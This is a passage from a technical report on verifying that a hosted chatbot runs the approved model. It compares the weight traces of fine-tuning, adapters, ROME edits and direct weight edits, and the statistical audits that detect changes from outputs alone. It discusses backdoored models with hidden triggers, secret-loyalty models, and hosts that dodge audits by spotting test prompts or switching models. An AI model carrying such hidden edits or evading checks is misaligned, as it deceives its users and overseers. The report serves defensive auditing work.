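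Low rank and sparsity are often confused, but neither implies the other, as two possible versions of ΔW for a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns show. In the first, every entry is 0.001, so all the rows are the same and the rank is 1, but no entry is zero. In the second, the diagonal entries are 0.064 and the rest are zero. More than 99.9% of the entries are zero, yet the rank is 4,096, the highest possible. Both versions have a Frobenius norm of 4.096.

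The two matrices also affect the model very differently. A layer multiplies its input a (a list of numbers, known as activations, that represents the text so far) by W, so changing W by ΔW changes the layer's output by ΔW·a (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025, *Watch the Weights*). For every input of length 1, the diagonal matrix moves the output by 0.064. The constant matrix moves it by 4.096, or 64 times as far, if the entries of that input are all equal, and doesn't move it at all if they sum to zero. The constant matrix is therefore a small example of a selective modification, yet it has the same norm as the diagonal matrix, which changes the output slightly for every input.

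A standard calculation, the *singular value decomposition*, splits any ΔW into rank-1 pieces like this:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here each v is an input direction, each u is the output direction it maps to, and each σ is the strength of that connection. The pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest. Because rounding makes almost every ΔW technically full rank in practice, researchers usually report an effective rank, the number of pieces needed to capture 90% or 95% of the change.

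### Full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. At each training step, the software calculates which way to move each weight to make the desired answers more likely, then moves it slightly in that direction. This requires the weights, a set of examples and several times the memory needed to run the model. The model can learn by imitating example answers, which is supervised fine-tuning, or by producing its own answers and having training make the high-scoring ones more likely, which is reinforcement learning.

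The individual changes are small. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared two models before and after each kind of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the average change in a weight was about 0.7% of the average weight in one model and 1.9% in the other. After reinforcement learning it was about 0.3% in both.

Researchers disagree more about how many weights move. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, 2025) found that 68.5% to 96% of weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning, against 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning, counting a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (*The Path Not Taken*, 2025) object that a fixed tolerance is unreliable because the gap between neighbouring storable numbers grows with the size of the number. Using a test equivalent to comparing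 the stored bits, they found 36% to 92% unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. The share of weights that change still varies between training runs. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026), full fine-tuning of two small models left at most 0.001% of weights unchanged, whereas in *TopoTuner* (2026), full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school maths problems changed only 27.5% of them by more than a millionth.

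Rounding explains much of why about 99% of a model's 16-bit weights don't change from one step of reinforcement learning to the next. Most models use a 16-bit number format, bfloat16, that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) calculates that an update to a weight w disappears in this format if it is smaller than roughly |w|/256. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. A typical step is about 0.000003, so it takes around 26 steps in the same direction to change the stored number. The training software keeps a 32-bit copy in which these small steps add up until they are large enough to change the 16-bit copy. If a host serves the 16-bit file, the verifier loses nothing by missing the changes that rounding removes, because the served model doesn't contain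 them.

Rounding is only part of the explanation. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that different teams had trained from the same base model by reinforcement learning on different data. In the block of layers they report on, the sets of changed weights overlapped by 55% to 60%, compared with the 37% to 47% expected by chance. Which weights changed therefore depended partly on the base model, so a map of the changed weights may not help the agency much in working out what the model learned.

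The rank of these changes is usually high. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) trained a model further on code and found that capturing 90% of the change ΔW took 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter, even at the earliest checkpoint. The reinforcement learning updates that Mukherjee and colleagues studied had more than 99% of the maximum rank although most entries were zero, like the diagonal matrix above. A narrower change may have lower rank. *Behemoth* (2026), which used a small model and synthetic data, found that full fine-tuning to change a single fact gave an effective rank below 40 out of a possible 256. An edit like the prepaid-card one is closer to that case than to further training on code, but a small synthetic model is weak evidence about an 8-billion-parameter chatbot.

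### Adapters, separate and merged

The most common adapter method is low-rank adaptation, from *LoRA* (2021). It leaves the original matrix W alone and trains only the two thin matrices, B and A:

ΔW = BA

For a 4096×4096 matrix at rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers. Their product has 16.8 million entries, each a sum of eight terms that will rarely be exactly zero, so these 65,536 numbers change nearly all of the matrix's weights. At two bytes per number, the adapter takes up about 130 kilobytes and the matrix about 34 megabytes.

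Adapters tend to change the weights less than full fine-tuning does. *NormTune* (2026) compared three adapter-type methods with full fine-tuning by summing the absolute weight changes in each layer. Even at rank 256, the adapters' totals were much smaller, particularly in the earlier layers. These smaller changes don't make adapters any safer. Zhong and Raghunathan collected models that comply with harmful requests when a planted trigger appears, and other researchers had used low-rank adapters to train in five of the trigger types.

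A host can use an adapter in two ways, which look entirely different to a verifier. One is to keep the adapter as a separate file. The serving software then adds B(A·a) to W·a, and the base file doesn't change. If the agency hashes only the 16-gigabyte base file, the hash will match even though claimants get the altered answers. This arrangement is ordinary commercial practice. *S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system that serves thousands of adapters over one shared base model, and *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) mentions set-ups in which a router chooses between separate adapters. The agency's record of the approved baseline should therefore list every adapter that the service may load, even if the list is empty.

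The other way is to merge the adapter by computing W + BA once and saving the result as the new matrix. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) notes that the merged model runs as fast as the original. Nothing in the file marks where the adapter was added, but the file's hash no longer matches the baseline's, and a verifier with a copy of the baseline can recover the change by subtraction.

It recovers BA only approximately, because the host has to round the merged weights. Where an entry of BA is smaller than about |w|/256, the sum may round back to the old weight, erasing the change. The surviving entries carry rounding errors that follow no simple pattern. The stored ΔW can therefore contain many zeros and have an exact rank far above 8, even if the contractor did merge a rank-8 adapter. A contract that permits rank-8 updates needs to specify how the agency will allow for this. It should also specify how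 many updates are permitted, because merging two rank-8 adapters can give a change of rank 16.

### Model editing

Model editing skips training on a large set of examples. It treats a weight matrix as a lookup table in which an input vector k, the key, retrieves an output vector v, the value. To make the matrix return a new value v for the key k, add

ΔW = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The bracketed term is the difference between the output the editor wants and the current output. Multiplying it by kᵀ gives a rank-1 matrix, which applies that correction to inputs that point in the same direction as k.

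For a two-dimensional example, let W be the identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, and let k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Then Wk = (1, 0), v − Wk = (−1, 1) and kᵀk = 1. So ΔW has the rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the edited matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The edited matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), as intended, and still sends (0, 1) to (0, 1).

The edit doesn't change the output for the second input because that input is at right angles to k. For any other input x, the output changes by (v − Wk) multiplied by kᵀx/(kᵀk), so the size of the change depends on how much x overlaps with k. For the input (1, 1), this fraction is 1, so the output changes by the full v − Wk, from (1, 1) to (0, 2). In a language model, the key for one subject overlaps with the keys for many others, so an edit by this formula would change their outputs too.

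Practical methods adjust the formula to limit the damage. The best known is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It changes one matrix in a middle layer. The key is the model's internal representation of a subject, such as the Space Needle, and the editor computes a value that makes the model give the new answer, such as Paris. The update is

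ΔW = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

where C summarises which keys occur in ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. If C is the identity, this is the simple formula again. Otherwise, it is the update that disturbs the existing keys least in total, subject to making the edit work.

To see what C does, suppose that the 2×2 matrix normally receives the key (1, 1) a hundred times for each time it receives (1, 0) or (0, 1). The formula now moves the output for the common key only from (1, 1) to about (0.99, 1.01), instead of to (0, 2). But it moves the output for the rare key (0, 1), which the simple edit left alone, to about (0.99, 0.01). A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which makes it much easier to change one output without disturbing others. Still, the formula puts the least weight on the inputs that are rarest in ordinary text, which a test drawn from ordinary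 text is also likely to miss.

Meng and colleagues tested for side effects by inserting false statements, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, and then asking about neighbouring subjects for which the original answer was still right. They counted how often the model gave the true answer a higher probability than the inserted one.

| | GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | GPT-J (6 billion parameters) |
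|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring facts still right, no edit | 78.1% | 83.0% |
| After a ROME edit | 75.4% | 78.9% |
| After fine-tuning one layer on the same statement | 40.4% | 10.3% |

ROME's edits also carried over to rewordings of the statement in 96% of cases or more, so asking the same question in different words would usually have revealed them. They did not carry over to the reverse of a statement. For example, changing where the model places the Space Needle doesn't change which landmark it names for Seattle. Fifteen volunteers also rated text from models edited with ROME as somewhat less fluent than text from models edited with a restricted kind of fine-tuning.

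The choice of test questions made a large difference. The fine-tuned GPT-2 XL got most questions about neighbouring facts wrong. When Meng and colleagues tested it on random unrelated facts instead, fine-tuning looked almost harmless, with a score of 23.2% against 24.2% for the unedited model. This suggests putting the agency's test questions close to the topics it worries about, since an edit about payment cards is more likely to affect answers about bank transfers than answers about housing forms.

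ROME's developers produced these results themselves, making one edit at a time to models that are now several years old. They presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not for large-scale updates, so the low spill-over may not hold for current models or for many edits.

An edit can greatly change a model's output on prompts about the edited fact. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured the KL divergence between edited and original models on such prompts. It averaged 6.0 for GPT-2 XL, meaning that the words the original would have chosen became roughly 400 times less likely, and it was higher for the three larger models.

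They also looked for the edit in the altered matrix without using the baseline. In GPT-2 XL, the strongest rank-1 component of the whole matrix pointed almost exactly the same way as the edit that planted a single fact (a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 is identical). The figure was 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. A verifier therefore has good reason to keep a full copy of the baseline for newer models, since subtracting it from the altered matrix leaves only the edit, apart from rounding. The baseline's singular values alone would be a poor substitute, because an edit can move each of them by at most the largest singular value of ΔW, so a small edit barely changes the large ones.

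### Direct edits to a few numbers

Someone who can write to the weight file can also overwrite individual weights without a training run, although finding useful changes may take a lot of work.

Suppose an intruder changes ten of the chatbot's 8 billion weights, each by about the size of a typical weight. The other 99.9999999% stay the same. Each changed entry adds at most one to the rank of ΔW, so the ranks across all the matrices sum to at most ten. The relative norm is √(10 / 8,000,000,000), or about 0.000035. If fine-tuning had moved every weight by 1%, the relative norm would be 0.01, nearly 300 times larger.

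The edit still changes the hash, however small it is, because the hash depends on every bit of the file. Saving the same weights in a different file format also changes the hash, so the agency should specify the format when it records the baseline.

Spot checks on the weights can't replace hashing the whole file, because they can miss an edit that changes only a few weights. Supervised fine-tuning left at most 18.8% of weights unchanged in the models Zhu and colleagues surveyed, so comparing two randomly chosen weights with the baseline would give at least a 96% chance of finding a difference. For the reinforcement learning model with the smallest share of changed weights, the agency would need to compare 35 weights for a 95% chance. If an adversary altered only ten weights out of 8 billion, it would need to compare about 2 billion for the same chance.

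Earlier work found that some language models depend on a handful of individual weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) followed up and reported that setting these weights to zero seriously damaged two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. But the finding doesn't hold for every model. In Gemma-2-9B-it, zeroing the largest-magnitude weights was harmless, so a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance.

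Damage of this kind is general rather than selective. Whether a direct edit is selective depends on the activations that the edited weight multiplies. Changing the entry in row i and column j of a weight matrix by an amount c changes output i by c times the jth activation, so the edit has no immediate effect when that activation is zero. Changing a weight that the model uses all the time will affect everything it does, while the same change to another weight may have no effect that a user could notice.

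### Why a small ΔW can be a large change in behaviour

The effect of an edit depends on which weights change as well as how far they move. Super weights are an extreme case, but this also holds for trained changes. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) trained small subsets of an adapter's parameters on maths problems, in Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Some subsets were random, and the others contained parameters the method had picked out as influential. The weights moved by similar amounts in both cases, but training the random subsets hardly changed the model's predictions, while training the selected ones changed them more per parameter than training the full adapter did.

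*Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) found a similar mismatch in two models with 120 billion parameters, one in bfloat16 and the other in the coarser NVFP4 format. By its measure, the weights shifted by about 0.00003 in both, but the benchmark gains differed. The study attributes the difference to which parts of the model each format allowed to change. In the bfloat16 model, 43% of the change was in a group of components called shared experts, which did not change in the NVFP4 model.

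These experiments don't support an agency approving every edit with ‖ΔW‖ below a set limit. The table lists the trace each method usually leaves, for a verifier that has both sets of weights.

| Route | Norm | Rank | Sparsity | Behavioural spill-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Usually the largest of the four | High, sometimes nearly full, but possibly lower for a single narrow lesson | Low after supervised training, often high after reinforcement learning | Depends on the training examples. Training one layer on one statement changed most neighbouring answers in GPT-J |
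| Adapter | Smaller than full fine-tuning in *NormTune*'s comparison | At most the adapter's rank, before rounding | Hardly any zeros in the matrices it covers, except where rounding restores the old weight | Depends on the training examples, and low rank doesn't prevent hidden triggers |
| Model editing (ROME) | Small across the model, but can be prominent in the edited matrix | 1 per edit, before rounding | Very high across the model, low within the edited matrix | About 3 to 4 points on neighbouring facts in the developers' tests |
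| Direct edit | Tiny if it touches few weights | At most the number of changed entries | Almost total | Anything from none to collapse, depending on which weights change |

The methods leave traces that overlap too much for the agency to infer with confidence which one was used. A high-rank change with many zeros could come from reinforcement learning or from an adapter that someone merged and rounded, and the contractor could combine several methods in one file. Identifying the method would not make the agency safe either. Shang and colleagues state that their proofs show an update has the agreed structure but do not guarantee that the model behaves well. A contract that allowed any rank-8 update would also allow one that makes the model recommend the prepaid card.

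## What can a verifier learn from outputs alone?

A verifier without weight access can't measure the norm, rank or sparsity of the weight change ΔW. It has to infer any change from the model's answers, which requires a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the deployed model gives every answer with the same probability as the approved baseline. The test's *power* is the probability that it rejects this hypothesis when the model has changed.

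For a given false alarm rate, power depends on the number of queries and on how much the edit changes the replies. Suppose the approved benefits chatbot starts half of its replies to a certain question with "You", and an edit raises this to 51%. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the agency needs about 27,000 replies for 95% power. If the edit raises the share to 100%, five replies are enough, because the approved model would start all five with "You" only 3% of the time. An auditor can therefore use fewer queries by getting more information from each reply, or by finding questions where a small change to the weights has a large effect on the reply.

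### Comparing samples of text

Gao and colleagues, whose test flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints, measure the distance between two sets of answers by *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the baseline and the service, and scores how similar each pair of answers is. Then

MMD = (average similarity of two baseline answers) + (average similarity of two service answers) − 2 × (average similarity of one answer from each)

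Suppose the agency asks for one-word answers about how payments arrive and scores a pair of answers as 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The baseline returns "transfer" half the time and "cheque" half the time, while the service returns "transfer" 80% of the time and "cheque" 20%. Two baseline answers match with probability 0.5, two service answers with probability 0.68, and one of each with probability 0.5. The MMD is therefore 0.5 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. To check whether chance could explain this difference, the agency can shuffle the pooled answers into two new groups a few hundred times and count how often the MMD between them is at least as large.

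Exact matching fails on longer answers because two of them will almost never be identical, even if they come from the same model. Gao and colleagues point out that Llama 3 picks each token from a vocabulary of 128,256, and that users often request 250 tokens. They therefore give partial credit for similar answers, for example by counting the positions at which two texts differ (the Hamming distance). They expect this to work better on small samples, although it misses some differences. For example, a score that only counts matching positions can't distinguish a model that answers AB or CD equally often from one that answers AD or CB equally often.

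Comparing outputs position by position also makes the test sensitive to formatting. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* reports that an MMD test flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service in every trial, apparently because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. With the space restored, the test flagged the model in 21% of trials.

The same study proposes an alternative for a verifier that can run the baseline itself. For each prompt, the auditor gets one answer from the service and 100 from its own copy. It scores every answer by its tokens' ranks in the baseline's list of likely next tokens (strictly, by the logarithm of the rank), so answers full of unlikely tokens score high. It then finds where the service's answer falls among the 100, as a fraction r between 0 and 1, and breaks ties at random. If the service runs the baseline, r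 is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. Over n prompts, the auditor sorts the fractions from smallest to largest and computes the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

With four prompts, evenly spaced fractions (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give the minimum of 0.02. Fractions of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.61, which an honest service would exceed about 2% of the time.

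The study compared the rank-based test with MMD on three models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. Each test was limited to 100 queries, with answers of at most 30 tokens. The rank-based test used 100 different prompts once each, and MMD used ten prompts ten times each. The researchers replaced a growing share of the baseline model's answers with the altered model's, from none to all, and averaged each test's power over that range. A test that couldn't detect the change would average about 0.05, the false alarm rate.

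| Change | Model | Rank-based test | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 4 bits | Gemma-2, 9B | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Quantization to 4 bits | Llama-3.2, 3B | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Quantization to 4 bits | Mistral, 7B | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Quantization to 8 bits | All three | 0.049 to 0.132 | 0.043 to 0.158 |
| Hidden system prompt that removes safeguards | Gemma-2 and Mistral | 0.858 to 0.895 | 0.753 to 0.816 |

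Both tests were good at detecting the hidden prompts, which affect every conversation, but neither reliably detected 8-bit quantization. The rank-based test did better than MMD on Llama and Mistral models fine-tuned with adapters on 500 examples, detecting the change within the first pass through the data. Moving an unmodified model to a different chip caused false alarms in only 6% to 9% of trials. Karvonen and colleagues note that both tests compare distributions of answers, so the host doesn't need to share its random seed.

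A verifier with only saved text can compare simpler features. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, had each of five OpenAI models write 4,400 fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. They measured properties such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary, and compared the distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. These features were enough to tell the models apart. An auditor that tests many features needs a stricter threshold for each, because with 20 independent features and a 5% false alarm rate on each, an unmodified model has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Comparing features also gives the auditor a hint about what changed, but distinguishing whole models is much easier than finding one altered answer.

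### Log-probabilities and near-ties

Some services return the logarithm of each token's probability along with the text. These values are far more informative than the tokens alone. In the example above, raising the probability of "You" from 50% to 51% moves its log-probability from −0.693 to −0.673. The agency can detect this shift in a handful of replies instead of 27,000, if the shift is larger than the numerical noise.

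Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, turned this into a monitoring method. They request a single output token, average the log-probabilities over repeated requests to reduce noise, and test whether the averages have changed since the last check. They report that the method can detect a single step of fine-tuning and costs a thousandth as much as earlier methods. But only some public services return log-probabilities.

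Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for similar sensitivity using only the text. Their method, B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), relies on prompts for which two next tokens are almost exactly tied. The model gives each candidate token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. A setting called *temperature*, T, controls how strongly it favours the highest score. With two candidates whose scores differ by a gap g, the leader's probability is

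p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

Suppose one weight in the last layer multiplies an activation of 5, and the product is added to the score for "card". If someone increases this weight by 1%, from 0.0200 to 0.0202, the score rises by 0.001. The table shows the effect on a prompt where "card" was tied with "transfer" and on one where "card" was well ahead.

| Prompt | Gap before and after | Probability of "card" at T = 1 | Probability of "card" at T = 0.0001 |
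|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 0 → 0.001 | 50% → 50.025% | 50% → 99.995% |
| Clear leader | 2 → 2.001 | 88.08% → 88.09% | 100% → 100% |

At a temperature of 1, the agency would need about 43 million replies to the tied prompt to detect the change with the error rates used earlier. At the lower temperature, a few replies are enough. The prompt with a clear leader can't reveal the change at that temperature, because the model picks "card" every time with or without it.

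Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. For small changes, the power of the best possible test depends on a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR² = (1/T²) · hᵀJᵀΣJh

Here h is the direction in which the weights moved, J describes how the scores respond to the weights, and Σ describes how the chosen token varies between replies. As T falls towards zero, 1/T² grows without limit. If one token has the highest score, Σ shrinks faster than 1/T² grows, and the ratio goes to zero. If two or more tokens tie for the highest score, Σ doesn't vanish, and the ratio goes to infinity for almost every direction h.

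In theory, exact ties should almost never happen, but Chauvin and colleagues found many, which they attribute to rounding and small variations between runs. The numerical noise that complicates other audits therefore helps the auditor find prompts for this one. The auditor sends short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those whose first output token varies. Of 20,000 prompts per model, between 105 and 1,182 qualified.

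The auditor then samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference. A later check needs three replies to each, or 15 in all. One prompt would not be enough, because an unchanged model with a 50–50 tie between two tokens gives three matching replies a quarter of the time. If the prompts behave independently, it would do so on all five prompts only about once in a thousand checks. B3IT scores each prompt by the total variation distance between old and new replies, then averages the five scores. For 50–50 ties, the average should be around 0.25 if the model is unchanged and 0.5 if it now always returns the same one of the two tokens.

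### The TinyChange results

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* also introduced TinyChange, a benchmark that alters copies of open models by controlled amounts. Chauvin and colleagues ran B3IT on nine of these models, which had 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned some copies, with or without adapters, for 1 to 4,096 steps of one example each. In other copies, they set some of the weights to zero (*pruning*), as few as about one in a million, or added random noise to the weights.

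Averaged over all models and changes, B3IT had an AUC of 0.90, meaning that a changed model looked more suspicious than an unchanged one 90% of the time. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking every hour would cost $2.20 a year. The next-best output-only method, an MMD test at a temperature of zero, had an AUC of 0.61 for the same money and 0.88 for $67 a year. The claim that B3IT costs a thirtieth as much is based on the $67 figure. After a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT's AUC was still 0.87. The paper's abstract calls B3IT "on par" with the best methods that read log-probabilities, but the results section says only that it approaches them.

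An AUC of 0.90 is modest for an hourly alarm. With a 1% false alarm rate, 8,760 checks a year would produce about 88 false alarms, and the stricter threshold needed for that rate would miss more of the changes. When Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 live endpoints daily for 23 days, they counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least another four. Eight endpoints met this condition. For one of them, the provider's public changelog directly confirmed that requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had been redirected to a 14-billion-parameter model. The changelog may also help to explain two of the others. The remaining five may or may not reflect real changes.

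B3IT doesn't work on every endpoint. In a separate search of 131 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues found usable prompts on 78%. Two other endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so outsiders couldn't see the first token it produced.

The agency would also do better to collect its reference replies from the contractor's servers than from its own machine, because a prompt that is tied on its machine may not be tied on theirs. Prompts that were tied in one provider's copy of a model tended to be tied in another provider's copy too, but the odds were only 2.4 times higher than for other prompts. The best time to collect the replies is when the agency has some other reason to trust the servers, such as just after checking the file's hash. If the prepaid-card edit is already in place by then, B3IT will treat the altered model as normal.

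### Testing every authorised configuration

The near-tie test is meant to react to any change, so a routine software update could trigger it. CertClaim, which Lu and colleagues developed for coding assistants, handles this with a list of authorised configurations.

The auditor first runs the approved model on coding tasks in each authorised configuration. It then gives similar tasks to the service and records several kinds of evidence, such as how often the assistant tests its own work, how many requests it makes and how it answers separate test prompts. With an open model, the auditor can also compute how likely the service's tokens are under the approved weights. For each configuration and each kind of evidence, the auditor calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the service were running the approved model in that configuration. It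 rejects the service only if every configuration fails.

The order in which the auditor combines the p-values matters. Suppose the host may run the model with reasoning on or off, and the audit gives these results:

| Evidence | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour on coding tasks | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Answers to test prompts | 0.01 | 0.60 |

The coding behaviour fits a model with reasoning on, but the test answers fit one with reasoning off, so neither configuration explains both rows. CertClaim takes the smallest p-value in each column and doubles it because there are two kinds of evidence. This gives 0.02 in both columns, below the 0.05 limit, so the service fails. In an audit of a 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-27B served in an authorised configuration, this rule detected the substitute every time, while judging each kind of evidence separately detected it 67% of the time.

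Lu and colleagues tested CertClaim on eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in 18 combinations of model, task set and software. Its average AUC was 0.992, while none of the six published methods they compared it with averaged above 0.77. At a false alarm rate of 1%, CertClaim detected 97% of substitutes. The guarantee on false alarms is proven mathematically for any amount of data, provided the calibration runs are representative of honest service. In one setting, the observed false alarm rate was 7.1% against a target of 5%, which Lu and colleagues consider compatible with chance.

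Detection was weakest on models whose weights were an average of the approved weights and those of a close relative. For Devstral, a small coding model, Lu and colleagues blended in up to 25% of the previous version. The test that compares token ranks detected at most 8.3% of these blends, however many prompts they used. But for a version of Devstral quantized to 6 bits, increasing the number of prompts from 400 to 1,600 raised detection from 8.3% to 91.7%. Detection of some close derivatives also fell when the host could recognise the test prompts, which is one reason to keep them secret.

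### If the queries never hit the trigger

The benefits agency can't be sure that B3IT would detect the prepaid-card edit, even though B3IT can detect one step of fine-tuning and the edit took more than one. Random noise in the weights shifts the scores on almost every prompt, so the auditor can use the prompt whose scores shift most. But a selective edit may noticeably shift the scores on only one prompt in 10,000, and a sensitive test of the other 9,999 could still find nothing.

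In Gao and colleagues' set-up, the overall MMD is an average of the MMDs for individual prompts, so a large difference on one prompt in 10,000 adds almost nothing. Lu and colleagues prove that if an altered service produces the same distribution of evidence as an honest one, no test can reject it more often than the test's guaranteed false alarm rate. A test with a guaranteed false alarm rate of 5% would therefore detect such a service at most 5% of the time.

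*Trust from afar* (2026) tested whether an auditor could detect versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, that were fine-tuned, compressed, backdoored or able to adapt to the audit. The choice of prompts affected detection more than the type of modification did. A backdoored version passed every ordinary set of prompts, but a single prompt exposed it when the auditor designed the prompts around the trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has to find it by chance, which is unlikely if the trigger is rare.

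The other methods have hardly faced this problem in published tests.

| Method | What the verifier needs | Requests per check | Changes tested | Any with a trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | Sample answers from the baseline | 100 in the comparison above | Quantization, hidden prompts, fine-tuning, other models | No |
| Rank-based test | A copy of the baseline that it can run | 100 | The same as for MMD | No |
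| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities from the service | Repeated one-token requests | Fine-tuning, pruning, noise | No |
| B3IT | Reference replies from a time when it trusted the service | 15 | Fine-tuning, pruning, noise | No |
| CertClaim | Honest runs in every authorised configuration | 6 coding sessions, plus test prompts | Other models, fine-tuned, quantized and blended versions | No |
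| *Trust from afar* | A trusted reference model | 1 if it knows the trigger | Fine-tuned, compressed, adaptive and backdoored versions | Yes |

A selective modification could still be detectable on prompts unrelated to its trigger. For example, a ROME edit also changes the outputs for other inputs that overlap with its key. When two candidate answers are nearly tied, a shift too small to change most answers can also change which one the model gives.

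Some of the experiments provide indirect evidence for this. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* detected harmful fine-tunes using prompts from ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Lu and colleagues altered models to stop refusing harmful requests, and one of these models also behaved differently on coding tasks. Audits using only coding tasks detected it 22.5% of the time with one batch of tasks and every time with four. They also tested an edit designed to preserve the model's behaviour. Audits using coding tasks detected this edit at most 17.5% of the time, but those using the separate test prompts detected it every time. However, none of these changes had a trigger, and the first two were broader than the prepaid-card edit.

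The secret-loyalty models that Lamerton and Roger built would be a better test case. Their KL divergence from the original on ordinary chat was below 0.006, which is small but could still shift a near-tie. If two tokens were exactly tied, a divergence of 0.006 would open a gap of about 0.22 between their scores, over 200 times the shift in the worked example. But the divergence is an average that might come mostly from a few tokens, and Lamerton and Roger didn't measure near-ties, so this doesn't prove that B3IT would have flagged the models.

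The theory doesn't settle the question either. Chauvin and colleagues show that a tied prompt reacts to almost every direction of change, meaning that a randomly chosen direction will affect it with probability one. But an adversary doesn't choose at random, and an edit tuned to leave other answers alone might be one of the exceptions. The GPT-2 backdoor is another reason for caution, since ordinary questions could not reveal it. The agency could reasonably run a near-tie test, because it requires so few resources, and investigate any lasting alarm. A pass would be weak evidence against a selective modification until someone measures how often such changes disturb near-ties.

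### Is output-only access enough?

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box*, argue that outside evaluators of general-purpose models need to examine the models' internals, because input-output tests can miss latent risks. They are mainly concerned with safety and legal compliance, but the argument is at least as strong for integrity, because a verifier with both sets of weights can find an edit without knowing its trigger. Tlaie and Farrell accept that deeper access creates its own security problems, and discuss how to protect both the evaluators and the developer's proprietary data.

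Defenders of output-only testing usually reply that most people who want to check a model have no other option. Lu and colleagues describe it as the only feasible approach for users of coding assistants, who can't read the weights or make the provider install special hardware. The same is true of anyone who pays for a model through a website. For closed models, the provider's own service may be the only reference available, which would rule out even the rank-based test.

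Output tests also cover system prompts and infrastructure, which a comparison of weights leaves out. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached users of the chatbot Grok on X because of rogue employees or bad updates. They also describe infrastructure faults at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Output tests can also help if the host shows the verifier one file and runs another, though *Trust from afar* holds that no statistical test on its own can rule out audit-time switching.

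Much of the disagreement comes from assuming different verifiers. Lu and colleagues assume a customer with no bargaining power, while Tlaie and Farrell assume formal external evaluations. The benefits agency is closer to the second case because it chooses the contractor and writes the contract. It can ask for weight access before it signs. If the contractor refuses, it can still ask for log-probabilities, control over the temperature and a list of the configurations the contractor intends to use. These all make output tests more sensitive or less prone to false alarms.

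## Which secrets must the verifier keep, and what do they protect?

Output tests work only if the host can't single out the verifier's requests and answer just those with the approved model. The verifier therefore has to hide something from the host, and it should choose what to hide assuming the host will learn everything else.

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs gave the standard advice on which secrets to keep. The second of his six rules for military ciphers was that a system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. This rule is the source of Kerckhoffs's principle, under which the adversary may know everything but the key. His third rule required, among other things, that users be able to change the key at will. An army can then replace a lost key the same day. If its security depended on a secret design, it would need a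 new cipher every time the enemy captured a manual.

An audit's method includes the statistical test, the software, the threshold and the number of queries. Much of this is in published papers, and former staff know the rest.

### What to hide and what to publish

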